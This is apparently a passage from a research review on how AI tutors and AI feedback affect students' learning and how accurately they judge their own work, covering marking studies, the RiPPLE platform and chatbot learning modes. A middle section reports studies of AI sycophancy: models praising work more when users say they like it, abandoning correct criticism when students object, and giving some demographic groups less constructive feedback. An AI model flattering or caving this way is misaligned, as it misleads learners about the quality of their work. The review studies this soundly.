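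Students who had used GPT Base did worse than the control group but did not rate their performance or learning clearly lower. Students who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better than the control group. Both groups were willing to give up exam time to have the AI back.

The question about performance has a weakness, however. Everyone in a class used the same tool, so if the whole class lost five marks, a student in the middle of it would still be right to answer "Average". The question about learning does not have this problem, and the GPT Base group noticed no clear loss there either. The evidence that GPT Tutor made students overconfident is also a little weaker than it looks. The researchers gave the tools to whole classes, but their analysis of this question treats classmates' answers as independent, which probably understates the uncertainty.

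The survey did not ask students to predict a mark, so it can show that a group's beliefs did not match its scores, but not how accurately each student judged their own work.

### Why help can feel like ability

Students' practice scores are normally a fairly good guide to how they will do in an exam. The control group scored 28 in practice and 32 in the exam. A GPT Tutor student who relied on their practice score would have expected about twice the exam score they got, because the practice score partly reflected the tutor's help.

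Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that this is widespread because AI improves people's work faster than their understanding, and people judge themselves by their work. Explanations can add to the problem, since a student can follow every line of a solution and still be unable to solve the next problem alone. Koch cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

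People can also lose track of how much the AI contributed. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, had Chinese undergraduates answer reasoning questions, and let two-thirds of them consult ChatGPT before giving a final answer. Half of those students also completed a short reflection first. The students who reflected judged more accurately how much they had relied on ChatGPT, and were less inclined to take credit for right answers and blame the AI or the task for wrong ones. They accepted ChatGPT's wrong advice 40% of the time, compared with 62% for those who used it without the reflection. Ren did not test what the students could do later without help.

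Trying to remember something gives people better evidence of what they know than reading it does, because they are likely to notice what they can't recall. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), people studied texts by rereading them, reading a study guide written by ChatGPT, or filling in blanks in such a guide. Those who filled in blanks were less overconfident than the others, though they did no better on the test overall.

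### Overestimating work done with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 Americans to answer 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT-4o. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. People in an earlier sample who had no AI averaged 9.5.

Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both samples and estimated that bias was about twice as large with AI. Their second study is a better test because they recruited people with and without AI at the same time and promised both groups extra pay for estimating their scores accurately. People with AI scored 13.3 and estimated 17.1, while people without it scored 9.7 and estimated 13.6. Both groups overestimated by just under four questions, so in these figures AI improved people's performance without making them better or worse at judging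 it.

Participants in the first study believed that ChatGPT would have got 17.7 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.7. They thought they would have got only 11.6 without it. So they distinguished their own ability from the AI's help, and much of their overestimate may have come from assuming that its answers were right. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

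A newer model would probably get nearly all of these questions right, so people who trusted it would estimate their assisted scores quite accurately. They could still badly misjudge how they would do without it.

### Learners who expected to do worse

Ballotti's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, compared three ways of practising after a statistics lecture: with AI throughout, with AI after a delay, and without AI. Participants then predicted how they would do on a test without help. Those with constant access to AI predicted lower scores than those without it, and Ballotti concludes that practising with AI harmed learning. The dissertation did not find the overconfidence reported in earlier research.

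*Designing Against Deskilling* found that participants underestimated their scores on the final test by between half a question and one question on average, and having AI made no significant difference to this. Perhaps people discount the help they have had when asked to predict a score without it. The Turkish students rated themselves only after the exam, and in 2023 they also had less experience of what happens when the chatbot is gone.

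However, learners who know that help is bad for them may still use it. Two of the researchers from the Turkish study, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, later worked with Stefanos Poulidis on a 12-week chess-training experiment. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 chess-club members with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or younger.

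The project's page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the two groups' training apps. Both apps alerted players when a position had an especially good move, without revealing it, and explained the move afterwards if they missed it. The only difference was a button that let one group see the best move at any time. That group improved by 30%, while the group without the button improved by 64%.

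Players used the button sparingly at first. Knowledge at Wharton reports that by the end they were pressing it every three or four moves, even though they told interviewers they knew it would hurt their learning. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. In Carless and Boud's terms, these players made a sound judgement but did not act on it.

The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether either kind of help was better than none. Players with the button also finished fewer training games, which may explain part of the difference. But the difference was still there weeks after the training ended.

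### An experiment in which free access worked better

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) expected to find that students should read before using AI. They gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics textbook for a test. One group had only the text. Another could also use a GPT-4-based tutor throughout, and a third could use it only after 10 minutes. All three groups then took the test without the text or the tutor.

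Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. They also scored 0.21 higher than students with restricted access, whose gain of 0.13 over the text-only group could easily be due to chance. The abstract reports the 0.21 difference as significant, but its p-value is 0.066, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is still evidence against the idea that more access always means less learning.

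The task was probably the most important difference from the Turkish study. The Turkish students had graded practice problems to hand in, so copying an answer brought an immediate reward. The Berlin students handed in no work and earned money only for the test and for estimating their scores accurately. They used the tutor to understand a text, and those who could use it from the start read for nearly six minutes before asking it anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found the effects named in its title on a task more like the Turkish one, in which people could ask ChatGPT for the answers to fraction problems.

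The learners differed too. The Berlin students were older. The tutor seemed to help them most if they said they rarely procrastinated or wanted distraction, but Fischer and colleagues treat these subgroup results as only suggestive.

The two tutors were also restricted in different ways. GPT Tutor was available throughout practice but would not give full solutions. The Berlin tutor was unavailable for 10 minutes and then answered freely. The delay left students with less time to use it, and they sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. Ballotti found no significant benefit from a delay either. The Berlin experiment is therefore evidence against making students wait, but it provides little evidence about tutors that give hints instead of answers.

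The Berlin students' beliefs partly resemble those of the GPT Tutor group. Both Berlin groups with AI estimated their scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the group without it did, but only the group with unrestricted access had clearly learned more. Fischer and colleagues describe the restricted group as somewhat overconfident relative to its gains. The study's estimates are too imprecise to establish this, since the restricted group's true gain could also have been 0.2 standard deviations.

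The experiment lasted only one session, which may have been too short for bad habits to form. The chess players also showed restraint at first.

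## AI comments on school essays and the accuracy of students' self-assessment

*Self-assessment accuracy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Liebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that directly measured how accurately each student judged their own work, which the survey of students in Turkey could not do. In the experiment, 459 upper secondary students wrote an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them, and assessed how well they had written it. They then revised the essay and assessed the new version. A randomly chosen group revised with comments from GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the rest revised without comments.

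Each student assessed their own essay twice, and one group read the AI's comments on it before the second assessment. The experiment could therefore show whether comments help students judge work that an AI has already commented on, but not whether those students would judge their next essay better on their own.

### Who became more accurate, and who less

On average, the AI comments made no significant difference to how accurately students assessed their own work. Students who had judged their first drafts badly improved in accuracy more with comments than similar students did without them. Students who had judged their first drafts well became less accurate after getting comments, but this result comes from exploratory analyses and needs confirming.

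Both changes could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Some students who misjudge a first draft badly are having an off day and will probably do better next time without help. Some who judge it almost perfectly have made a lucky guess. If researchers looked only at students who got comments, they would expect the worst judges to improve and the best to get worse even if the comments did nothing.

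Students in the comparison group drift too, which helps separate drift from the effect of the comments. Suppose students misjudge their first draft by 20 marks, then misjudge the revision by 14 if they got no comments and by 10 if they did. Six of the ten marks of improvement would have happened anyway, so only the other four can be credited to the comments. Liebenow and colleagues made this kind of comparison for students who began as poor judges of their own work, so drift alone is unlikely to explain those students' improvement.

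The decline in accuracy among good judges needs the same check. If their estimates were initially 3 marks out, and later 6 marks out without comments but 8 with them, the comments would account for only two of the five marks of decline. There is indirect reason to think the comments caused some of the decline. If they helped the poor judges but had an average effect near zero, they must have made some other students less accurate than they would have been. But an average effect that isn't statistically significant could still be slightly positive, so this is not conclusive.

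*Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* (Meyer, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) reports what appears to be the same experiment, with the same task, model and number of students. Students with AI comments improved their essays slightly more (d = 0.19), and reported more motivation (d = 0.36) and more positive emotions (d = 0.34). By these measures the comments were a modest success, but the measures did not show that some students had become worse at judging their own essays.

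### How closely AI marks match teachers' marks

The result may have been mixed because the AI's comments were not always right. Researchers usually test AI judgement with marks, which are easier to compare than comments, and they have tested much newer models than GPT-3.5.

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The correlation between the best model's marks and the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, but only 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. For comparison, they cite a study of psychology marking in which correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units.

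All three models bunched their marks in the middle. On average, they gave work that teachers marked below 50 11.6 marks more than the teachers did, and first-class work (70 or above) 11.9 marks fewer. Teachers' errors probably explain some of this gap. An essay marked 45 may have had a severe marker, in which case any second marker would probably give it more. But the models' marks were also much less spread out than the teachers', so the bunching was real. Telling the models to avoid bunching did not make their marks more accurate.

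A student may not learn much by asking a second chatbot. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Each model also gave nearly the same mark when asked again, which could easily make a wrong mark look reliable.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. They measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalises large disagreements most. The best model reached 0.60, while human raters reach about 0.75 with each other. On a scale from 1 to 6, the models gave an average of 4.0 to essays that humans had given a 6, and 2.15 to essays that humans had given a 1.

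The human scores used as the standard rose so steeply with essay length that a formula using only word count, fitted to 100 marked essays, agreed with the raters better than any of the 18 models did. Longer essays may well have been better, but raters may also have rewarded length for its own sake.

The best commercial models may now mark about as well as people. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 in the same study, though on only 50 essays, so the true figure could be from about 0.59 to 0.85. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on mock GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at about 16. On English essays, GPT-5.5's marks agreed better with those of two examiners (0.75) than the examiners' marks agreed with each other (0.65). This is possible because a mark between two examiners' marks is closer to each of them than they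 are to each other. The researchers work for Medly AI, the company that wrote the mock exams, and the English test had only eight questions.

It is unclear why the models did so much better here than on the university assignments. The examiners' detailed mark schemes might explain the difference, but none of the three models that Corsi and colleagues tested did better when given a university's full rubric.

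Rangel and Davalos tested 18 models, and 12 of them gave lower marks than humans on average. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that models tended to mark harshly. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested were slightly harsh on average but very generous to the weakest work. These findings don't support the idea that AI marking is generally lenient.

### An example with three students

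Suppose three students mark their own essays, see an AI's mark, and move their own mark halfway towards it. The AI's marks below are off by the average error that Corsi and colleagues found at each level, rounded to whole marks.

| Student | Teacher's mark | Self-mark before | AI's mark | Self-mark after | Error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 58 | 60 | 59 | +10 → +11 |
| B | 62 | 76 | 60 | 68 | +14 → +6 |
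| C | 74 | 70 | 62 | 66 | −4 → −8 |

Student B rates an average essay far too highly, and the AI's mark helps a lot. Student A is also too optimistic, but the AI's mark is within two points of the self-mark and seems to confirm it. Student C, the best judge of the three, ends up twice as far from the teacher's mark as before.

Two of the three students have become less accurate, even though the fall in the group's bias from +6.7 to +3 looks like good progress. As in the experiment by Liebenow and colleagues, the least accurate student improved and the most accurate got worse. But the students in that experiment got comments from an older model, and real students may ignore a mark or accept it completely, so the example shows only that an AI with these errors could produce such a result.

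Student A's problem may be common. Pinedo and colleagues found that weak writers overrated their essays and strong writers underrated theirs. AI marks also tend to be too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones, so when a student and an AI agree about an essay, both may be wrong in the same way.

### Flattery in AI comments

Comments can be flattering even when marks are harsh. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user, and had another model judge which feedback was more positive. Leaving out ties, the feedback given with the remark was judged more positive in 80% of comparisons when the user added "I wrote", 95% when the user added "I really like", and 2% when the user claimed to dislike the work. If the remarks had no effect, each figure would be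 about 50%.

A student who tells an AI what they think of their essay may just get their own opinion back. This is a problem for exercises that begin with a self-assessment. Students should probably write it down but keep it from the AI until they have read its comments. Instructions to the AI also help. When Naveed and Fain told the model to put accuracy before agreement, the 95% fell to 65%.

But people may not welcome the more honest version. In a separate study, 200 people discussed political questions with the model, and those who got the version told to be accurate found it less respectful and less satisfying. Flattery did not noticeably harm people's writing, at least in the short term. Another 198 people drafted two emails, got feedback and revised them, and the final emails were about equally good whether the model was objective or flattering. The researchers did not measure how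 well people judged their own emails, though flattery would probably harm that most.

An AI may also start with a fair criticism and then drop it when the student objects. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on common misconceptions in six subjects, mostly sciences. Simulated students resisted correction by citing their notes, asking not to be told they were wrong, or using advanced terms that did not apply. Both models sometimes gave in. GPT-5.2 did so more often when students cited their notes or asked not to be told they were wrong, while the advanced terms often misled Claude Sonnet 4.5.

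In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) found that the accuracy of models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families fell by up to 15 percentage points when a student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by up to 15 points when the student mentioned the right one. Students who know least probably suffer most from this. Newer models may be steadier, but results from 2026 suggest the problem hasn't gone away.

*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compared the feedback AI gave on the same essays when the writer was described differently. Students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism than their counterparts. A teacher who adds such details to personalise the feedback could leave those students with less information about what to improve.

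The effect of inflated praise on self-assessment is less clear. Ernst, Prinz-Weiß and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy*, gave 154 trainee teachers a short test on Pythagoras' theorem, then told each of them a score that was either correct or up to three points too high or too low. Trainees who got inflated scores felt more capable than those who got deflated ones. But the false scores had no significant effect on how accurately trainees judged their answers on a second test.

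This is mildly reassuring, but the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one. The trainees also rated their confidence one question at a time, so they could rely on whether they knew how to solve each problem. Someone judging an essay has less evidence and may rely more on earlier praise. Ernst and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (2012) in which overly positive feedback made people overconfident. Neither study tested repeated praise from a chatbot, which could have a larger effect than a single false score.

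### How students appraise AI comments

Students do sometimes notice flattery in AI feedback. In Wood's *From Apprehension to Application*, 15 Master's students at a British university compared several kinds of feedback on their portfolios. They found AI feedback the least useful because it was generic and too positive, and they checked it against other sources. They had attended workshops on feedback and AI, so other students might be less critical.

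Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, found no such preference for teachers among 238 trainee primary teachers in Padua. Their 47 project groups got feedback from a teacher, o4-mini or DeepSeek R1, and were similarly satisfied with all three. Their projects also improved by similar amounts, although some of the improvement may have come simply from revising. The AI models had the course materials and a rubric that students had helped to write, which may be why students did not find the AI feedback generic.

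Students may not know which feedback comes from an AI. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Rüdian and colleagues in which 22 students guessed whether a teacher or an AI had written their feedback. Thirteen were right, about as many as expected by chance. Students may still be able to judge the quality of a comment without knowing who wrote it.

In a semester-long study by Karjus and colleagues, students' opinions of AI feedback changed with experience. In autumn 2025, 283 students, most of whom used ChatGPT, appraised AI comments on up to 13 essays each. Of these appraisals, 57% were favourable and 34% mixed. In the first round, 67% mainly credited the feedback with giving them something to act on, but only 43% did in the last round. Complaints that the AI had misread the essay or the task peaked at 19% in the twelfth round.

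At least some of the complaints seem to have been justified. After the fourth round, the teachers changed the prompt to make the comments more specific to each essay, and fewer students then complained that the feedback was generic. This suggests that students can recognise vague feedback. Karjus and colleagues did not test whether students can recognise wrong feedback, which would have required checking the comments independently or planting errors in them.

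The students' growing dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence of better judgement. Those who found the feedback helpful did not reflect more deeply in their next essay. More fundamentally, many students may not have written the essays themselves. An AI-text detector classed 8.5% of essays as probably AI-generated in the first round and 40% in the last. The detector does not officially support Estonian, though it made no mistakes on a small test set of fully human and fully generated texts. Students who submit a generated essay may have no clear idea what it was meant to say, which makes it hard for them to tell whether the feedback is based on a misreading.

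## Three ways of delivering AI feedback at the University of Queensland

An AI comment can improve or distort a student's judgement only if the student pays attention to it. At the University of Queensland in Australia, thousands of students write study material for each other on an online platform called RiPPLE, and researchers can see from its logs what students do after getting AI help. Students also rate their own work and each other's on RiPPLE, so researchers could use it to study how accurate the self-ratings are.

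### How RiPPLE works

A student on RiPPLE might write a multiple-choice question for a web design course, with one right answer, several plausible wrong ones and explanations. Students can also write flashcards, notes and worked examples. After writing a draft, they can get some form of AI help, revise the draft, rate it from 1 to 5 and submit it.

Several classmates then score the work for accuracy, clarity, fit with the topic and teaching value, and the platform combines their scores into a mark out of 5. That mark determines whether the work joins the class's pool of practice material. As Khosravi, Kitto and Williams (2019) explain in *RiPPLE*, students also get a profile that includes the platform's estimate of what they know, much like the open learner models in the Cognitive Tutors.

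### AI help for students reviewing classmates' work

Students have to judge each other's work on RiPPLE. *Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI help with this taught them anything. For four weeks in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, students in ten courses wrote reviews with software that checked for faults, such as making no suggestions or repeating the student's earlier comments. When it found one, it prompted the student to improve the review.

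The researchers randomly assigned 1,625 students to four groups for the next four weeks. One group kept getting the prompts, one stopped getting them, one got a checklist for monitoring their own reviews instead, and one got both the prompts and the checklist.

PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it* reports that students who lost the prompts wrote reviews that were shorter, less relevant to the work, and more like their earlier ones. Students with only the checklist also wrote worse reviews than those with prompts, and adding the checklist to the prompts made no significant difference. Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it.

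The experiment is good evidence that the prompts improved reviews while students had them, but weaker evidence that students learned nothing. All the students had prompts at first, so the researchers could not compare those who lost them with students who had never had any. Some of the measures covered the same faults that the software looked for, which favoured the prompts. The prompts also stopped all at once, and students might have kept more of the benefit if the prompts had been phased out gradually.

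RiPPLE later used generative AI to comment on students' draft reviews. *AI assistance in peer feedback provision* (Pozdniakov, Brazil and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,670 cases in which 433 students in one large course received these comments. Students revised their reviews in only 9% of cases. They were more likely to revise when the AI's comments were less accurate, less complete or less positive. The researchers suggest that these comments may have caught students' attention because something seemed to need correcting.

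An earlier report on the same reviews, in the collection *Enhancing Peer Feedback Practices with Generative AI* (Greisel, Hornstein and colleagues, 2025), offers more ordinary explanations for the low uptake. Students got marks mainly for effort in completing a review, so they had little reason to improve it, and the interface may have made revising awkward.

The AI's comments were also long and extremely positive. They averaged 302 words, whereas students' own reviews had averaged 25 a few years earlier, according to *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023). Only 2.7% of the AI's suggestions concerned the subject matter. A student who ignores 300 words of mostly praise and general advice may be deciding sensibly, so low uptake does not necessarily show poor judgement.

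### Comments, a chatbot and a guided process

Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, compared three ways of helping students with the study material they were writing. The paper, from August 2026, covers 13,037 students, 51,296 pieces of work and 70 course offerings. Students got a different version of the help in each of three semesters:

- **Comments to read** (first semester of 2025): students asked for comments on a draft and got a list of strengths and suggestions. They could not reply or ask questions.
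- **An optional chatbot** (second semester of 2025): an icon in the editor opened a chat, with suggested requests such as help with writing the answer choices. The AI did not comment unless a student asked it to.
- **A guided process** (first semester of 2026): students got a list of strengths and suggestions, and the platform invited them to select the suggestions they wanted to work on. They could then discuss these with a chatbot that had their selections.

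The paper calls these Directed, Self-Directed and Enacted Feedback. The table shows estimates from statistical models that account for many students contributing several pieces of work. Uptake here means that the student edited the work after getting help.

| | Comments to read | Optional chatbot | Guided process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work | 14,425 | 15,548 | 21,323 |
| Uptake | 14.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
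| Edits per piece | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| Students' confidence in their work (1–5) | 4.13 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Classmates' rating (0–5) | 4.19 | 4.24 | 4.33 |

Students opened the optional chatbot for about 1% of drafts, and they asked it for help and then edited their work in only 32 of 15,548 cases. Alsaiari and colleagues point out that students first had to notice that they needed help, decide to ask for it and work out what to ask. The students in the Turkish experiment readily asked their chatbot for answers, but they had maths problems they could not solve. Someone who has just drafted a quiz question may not see anything wrong with it. Some students may also have used ChatGPT in another window, which RiPPLE's logs would not show.

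In the guided process, students selected suggestions for 63% of drafts and skipped this step for the rest. They edited 28.9% of all drafts (a raw figure, before modelling). Even if all those edits followed a selection, students edited fewer than half of the drafts for which they had selected suggestions.

Alsaiari and colleagues say the process worked by "requiring students to select, evaluate, and act on feedback suggestions", but students could skip all of these steps. Choosing a suggestion might lead a student to compare it with the draft and so generate internal feedback, though a click does not prove that this happened. The AI had also judged the work first, so students chose from the faults it had found and did not have to look for any it had missed.

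### Whether the guided process made the difference

The guided process has the highest figures for uptake, edits, confidence and quality. But Alsaiari and colleagues did not randomly assign students to the three versions, so the students or their courses may have differed from one semester to the next.

Classmates' ratings suggest that differences between the semesters matter. Students offered the optional chatbot were rated 0.05 points higher than students given comments to read, even though hardly any used the chatbot. The comments probably didn't make the work worse, so something else about the semesters probably made a difference of about that size. The guided process was only 0.08 points ahead of the optional chatbot, so differences between semesters could explain much of that lead too.

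The AI model also changed, from GPT-4o mini in the two 2025 versions to GPT-5 mini in the guided process. Students may have edited more because the newer model wrote better comments. By 2026, students had also had another year to get used to AI tools.

The difference in uptake is hard to interpret because the researchers defined uptake differently for each version. Students who had comments to read counted as taking up the feedback only if they went straight from the comments to the editor, whereas any later edit counted in the guided process. The number of edits per piece, which is more comparable, was also much higher with the guided process, so the differing definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. Neither measure shows whether students followed the AI's suggestions when they edited.

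The quality scores are also incomplete. Classmates' ratings are missing for 23% of the work from the guided process, compared with about 4% for each of the other versions. If the unrated pieces would have scored about 0.6 points lower on average than the rated ones, the guided process would have no advantage over comments to read.

The low use of the optional chatbot is the firmest result, because differences between the two groups of students are unlikely to explain a fall in uptake from 14.1% to 0.1%.

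A smaller randomised trial provides better evidence that the form of AI help affects how students use it. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) gave 329 students on a design and programming course one of three kinds of AI comment for a semester. Some got instructions, such as a more plausible wrong answer to use in their question. Others got questions to think about, such as whether one of the wrong answers seemed less related than the others. The rest got a mixture of both.

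Students revised 21.1% of their work after instructions, 12.1% after reflective questions and 27.5% after the mixture. The difference between instructions and the mixture could easily be due to chance, but students revised significantly less with reflective questions alone. The researchers suggest that students who got these questions may have thought about them and decided to leave their work unchanged. That is possible, but half the time they submitted their work within about a minute of getting the comments, which left little time to think.

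The three groups' final work did not differ significantly in quality, and neither did their ratings of it. The extra revisions may have been too minor to matter, or the drafts may already have been good enough that there was little to gain.

### Confidence and accuracy

In the 2026 study, students' confidence was 0.07 points higher with the guided process than with comments to read. This is the difference you would see if seven in every hundred students rated their work one point higher. Alsaiari and colleagues think the guided process may have given students a clearer basis for judging their work. They also say that higher confidence need not mean greater accuracy, which they did not analyse.

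RiPPLE already collects much of the data for that analysis. In the 2025 trial, "confidence" was a student's rating of the quality of their own work, from very low to very high. If students in the 2026 study answered the same question, researchers could compare each self-rating with the classmates' rating of the same piece. They would need to do this for individual students, because a small rise in confidence makes students more accurate if they underrate their work but less accurate if they overrate it.

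Students wrote one piece in each of four rounds, so researchers could also check whether self-ratings moved closer to classmates' ratings over the semester. However, students rated their work after any AI help, so those who got comments have no self-ratings from before they saw them. Nearly all the students with the optional chatbot judged their work without the AI, but their ratings are available for only 31% of the pieces. A future study could ask for ratings before and after the comments, then remove the AI for the last round, as Darvishi and colleagues did with the prompts.

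### What classmates' ratings cannot show

In the table, students' average ratings of their own work are slightly lower than their classmates' ratings in all three semesters, by between 0.06 and 0.21 points. This doesn't necessarily mean that students underrated their work, because the two scales are different and classmates may be too generous.

In *Assessing the quality of student-generated content at scale* (2023), Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues analysed 77,297 reviews of 12,803 pieces of student work. Students tended to overrate what they reviewed, and average and median ratings did not reliably identify poor work. Methods that accounted for each reviewer's reliability did better, but the researchers still thought teachers needed to check. If a student and their classmates all overrate the same weak question, the student's self-rating will look accurate by comparison.

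Students may also find some aspects of quality especially hard to judge. In *Quality Agreement on Learnersourced Multiple Choice Questions*, Glassey and Bälter had students and four teachers review the same student-written programming questions on another platform. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the reviewers as a group scored 0.94 on whether a question belonged to the course, but only 0.20 on whether it called for higher-order thinking. The teachers agreed fairly well with each other about higher-order thinking (0.61), but the students did not (0.21). Classmates' ratings may therefore be a reasonable check on a question's relevance, but a poor check on whether it calls for higher-order thinking.

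A rubric may help a little. In a randomised experiment by Gyamfi, Hanna and Khosravi, also at the University of Queensland, some students judged classmates' work with a rubric and others without one. The rubric slightly increased agreement about quality, but students who agree can still be wrong, for instance if they share a misconception about the subject.

Teachers' marks would be a better standard. RiPPLE already sends teachers some work that could benefit from expert review, but this work is unlikely to be typical, so teachers would need to mark a random sample. Even then, they would be marking work that students had written with AI help. A student who correctly gives their question 5 out of 5 after fixing the faults the AI pointed out might not have noticed those faults alone.

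## Chatbots set to guide learners instead of answering

At the University of Queensland, students could skip every step of the guided process and still submit their work. Students using a general chatbot have even more freedom, since it can help them through a problem or just solve it. Several companies have added learning modes, in which the chatbot asks questions and gives hints before answering. Whether students using these modes become better judges of their own work probably depends a good deal on whether the student or the chatbot judges an answer first.

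### Learning modes in general chatbots

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that works through problems step by step. According to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025), it asks guiding questions suited to the student's goal and skill level. OpenAI wrote the instructions behind it with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. Its aims include active participation and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

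At its launch, study mode was an ordinary ChatGPT model with special instructions. OpenAI chose this approach to learn quickly from students' feedback, and accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. In June 2026, OpenAI still warned on its help page that study mode might give a direct answer, and told students they could ask for hints or quizzes instead. Students therefore have to notice when the tutor is helping too much.

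Google offers Guided Learning in Gemini, and Anthropic has a learning mode for Claude. *Designing Against Deskilling* says all three companies' modes emphasise guiding questions and support for learners' reasoning. Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, launched Khanmigo, a tutor with a similar purpose, in 2023.

A tutor can ask many questions without asking students to assess their own work. "What do you know about parallel lines?" tests a student's knowledge. To prompt a self-assessment, the tutor could ask, "How sure are you, and how could you check?" In the Turkish experiment, GPT Tutor asked students for their attempts but then told them whether they were right. OpenAI aims to develop students' metacognition, but that leaves open whether students should judge their work before the tutor does.

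Students also have to turn on a learning mode themselves, and ordinary ChatGPT is available on the same account. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which users who also had access to an unrestricted assistant used it to get around restrictions. Making the mode compulsory might not be much better, because the paper also cites evidence that withholding answers can demotivate weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system.

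The experiments below tested research tools or training, so they apply to the commercial modes only indirectly.

### One problem with two tutors

This invented example shows how the order of judging matters. A student has to add 2/3 and 1/4. She adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately and gets 3/7.

The first tutor tells her that 3/7 is wrong and suggests finding a common denominator. She rewrites the fractions as 8/12 and 3/12, gets 11/12, and the tutor confirms it. She has done the arithmetic herself, which is better than copying the answer. But the tutor found the mistake and decided when it was fixed. If she adds the bottom numbers again in an exam, nobody will point out the mistake.

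Before commenting on the answer, the second tutor asks how sure she is, from 0 to 100, and how she could check 3/7 without redoing the sum. She says 90 and can't think of a check. The tutor asks whether the answer should be more or less than 2/3. She realises it should be more, notices that 3/7 is less than a half, and lowers her confidence to 5. The tutor now agrees that the answer is wrong and gives the same hint about denominators. When she gets 11/12, she says she is 85% sure because it is somewhat more than 2/3. The tutor then confirms it.

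Both students end up with the right answer, but the second also has a way of catching this mistake without a tutor. Her teacher can see that she was 90% sure of a wrong answer, which the first conversation would not have shown.

The second tutor needs to ask how sure she is after right answers too. If it asks only after wrong ones, she will soon learn that the question means "try again". Its question about 2/3 is also a hint, so it should gradually give less of this help. When she adds 3/5 and 1/3, it could ask how sure she is and have her check her answer without suggesting how. Later, it could wait for her to offer both. This all takes longer, and a student who just wants to finish her homework may find it annoying.

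### Explaining the answer back

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared an ordinary chatbot with three ways of making learners do more of the thinking. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students at European universities, to one of four versions of a system called Deep3, which ran on Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta:

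- The ordinary chatbot gave a single full answer.
- The "future-self" version gave an explanation, asked the learner to explain it back in their own words, and then commented on what they wrote.
- The contrastive version offered counterarguments and common misconceptions for the learner to respond to.
- The guided version broke the problem into steps and refused to give the final answer unless the learner pressed a button for it.

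Participants used their version of the chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers.

On the concept task, people with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 but scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who explained the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. If we convert both scales to percentages, the first group's rating was 28 points above its score and the second group's was 4 points above. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining the answer back brought perceived understanding closest to actual understanding.

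This result is plausible, because people who try to explain something in their own words usually notice what they can't explain. But it rests on group averages, which can hide individual errors, and the researchers did not report testing whether the gap between belief and score differed between groups. Someone who rates their understanding as 5 also may not expect full marks. The difference in marks on this task was uncertain too (p = 0.073 after correcting for several comparisons).

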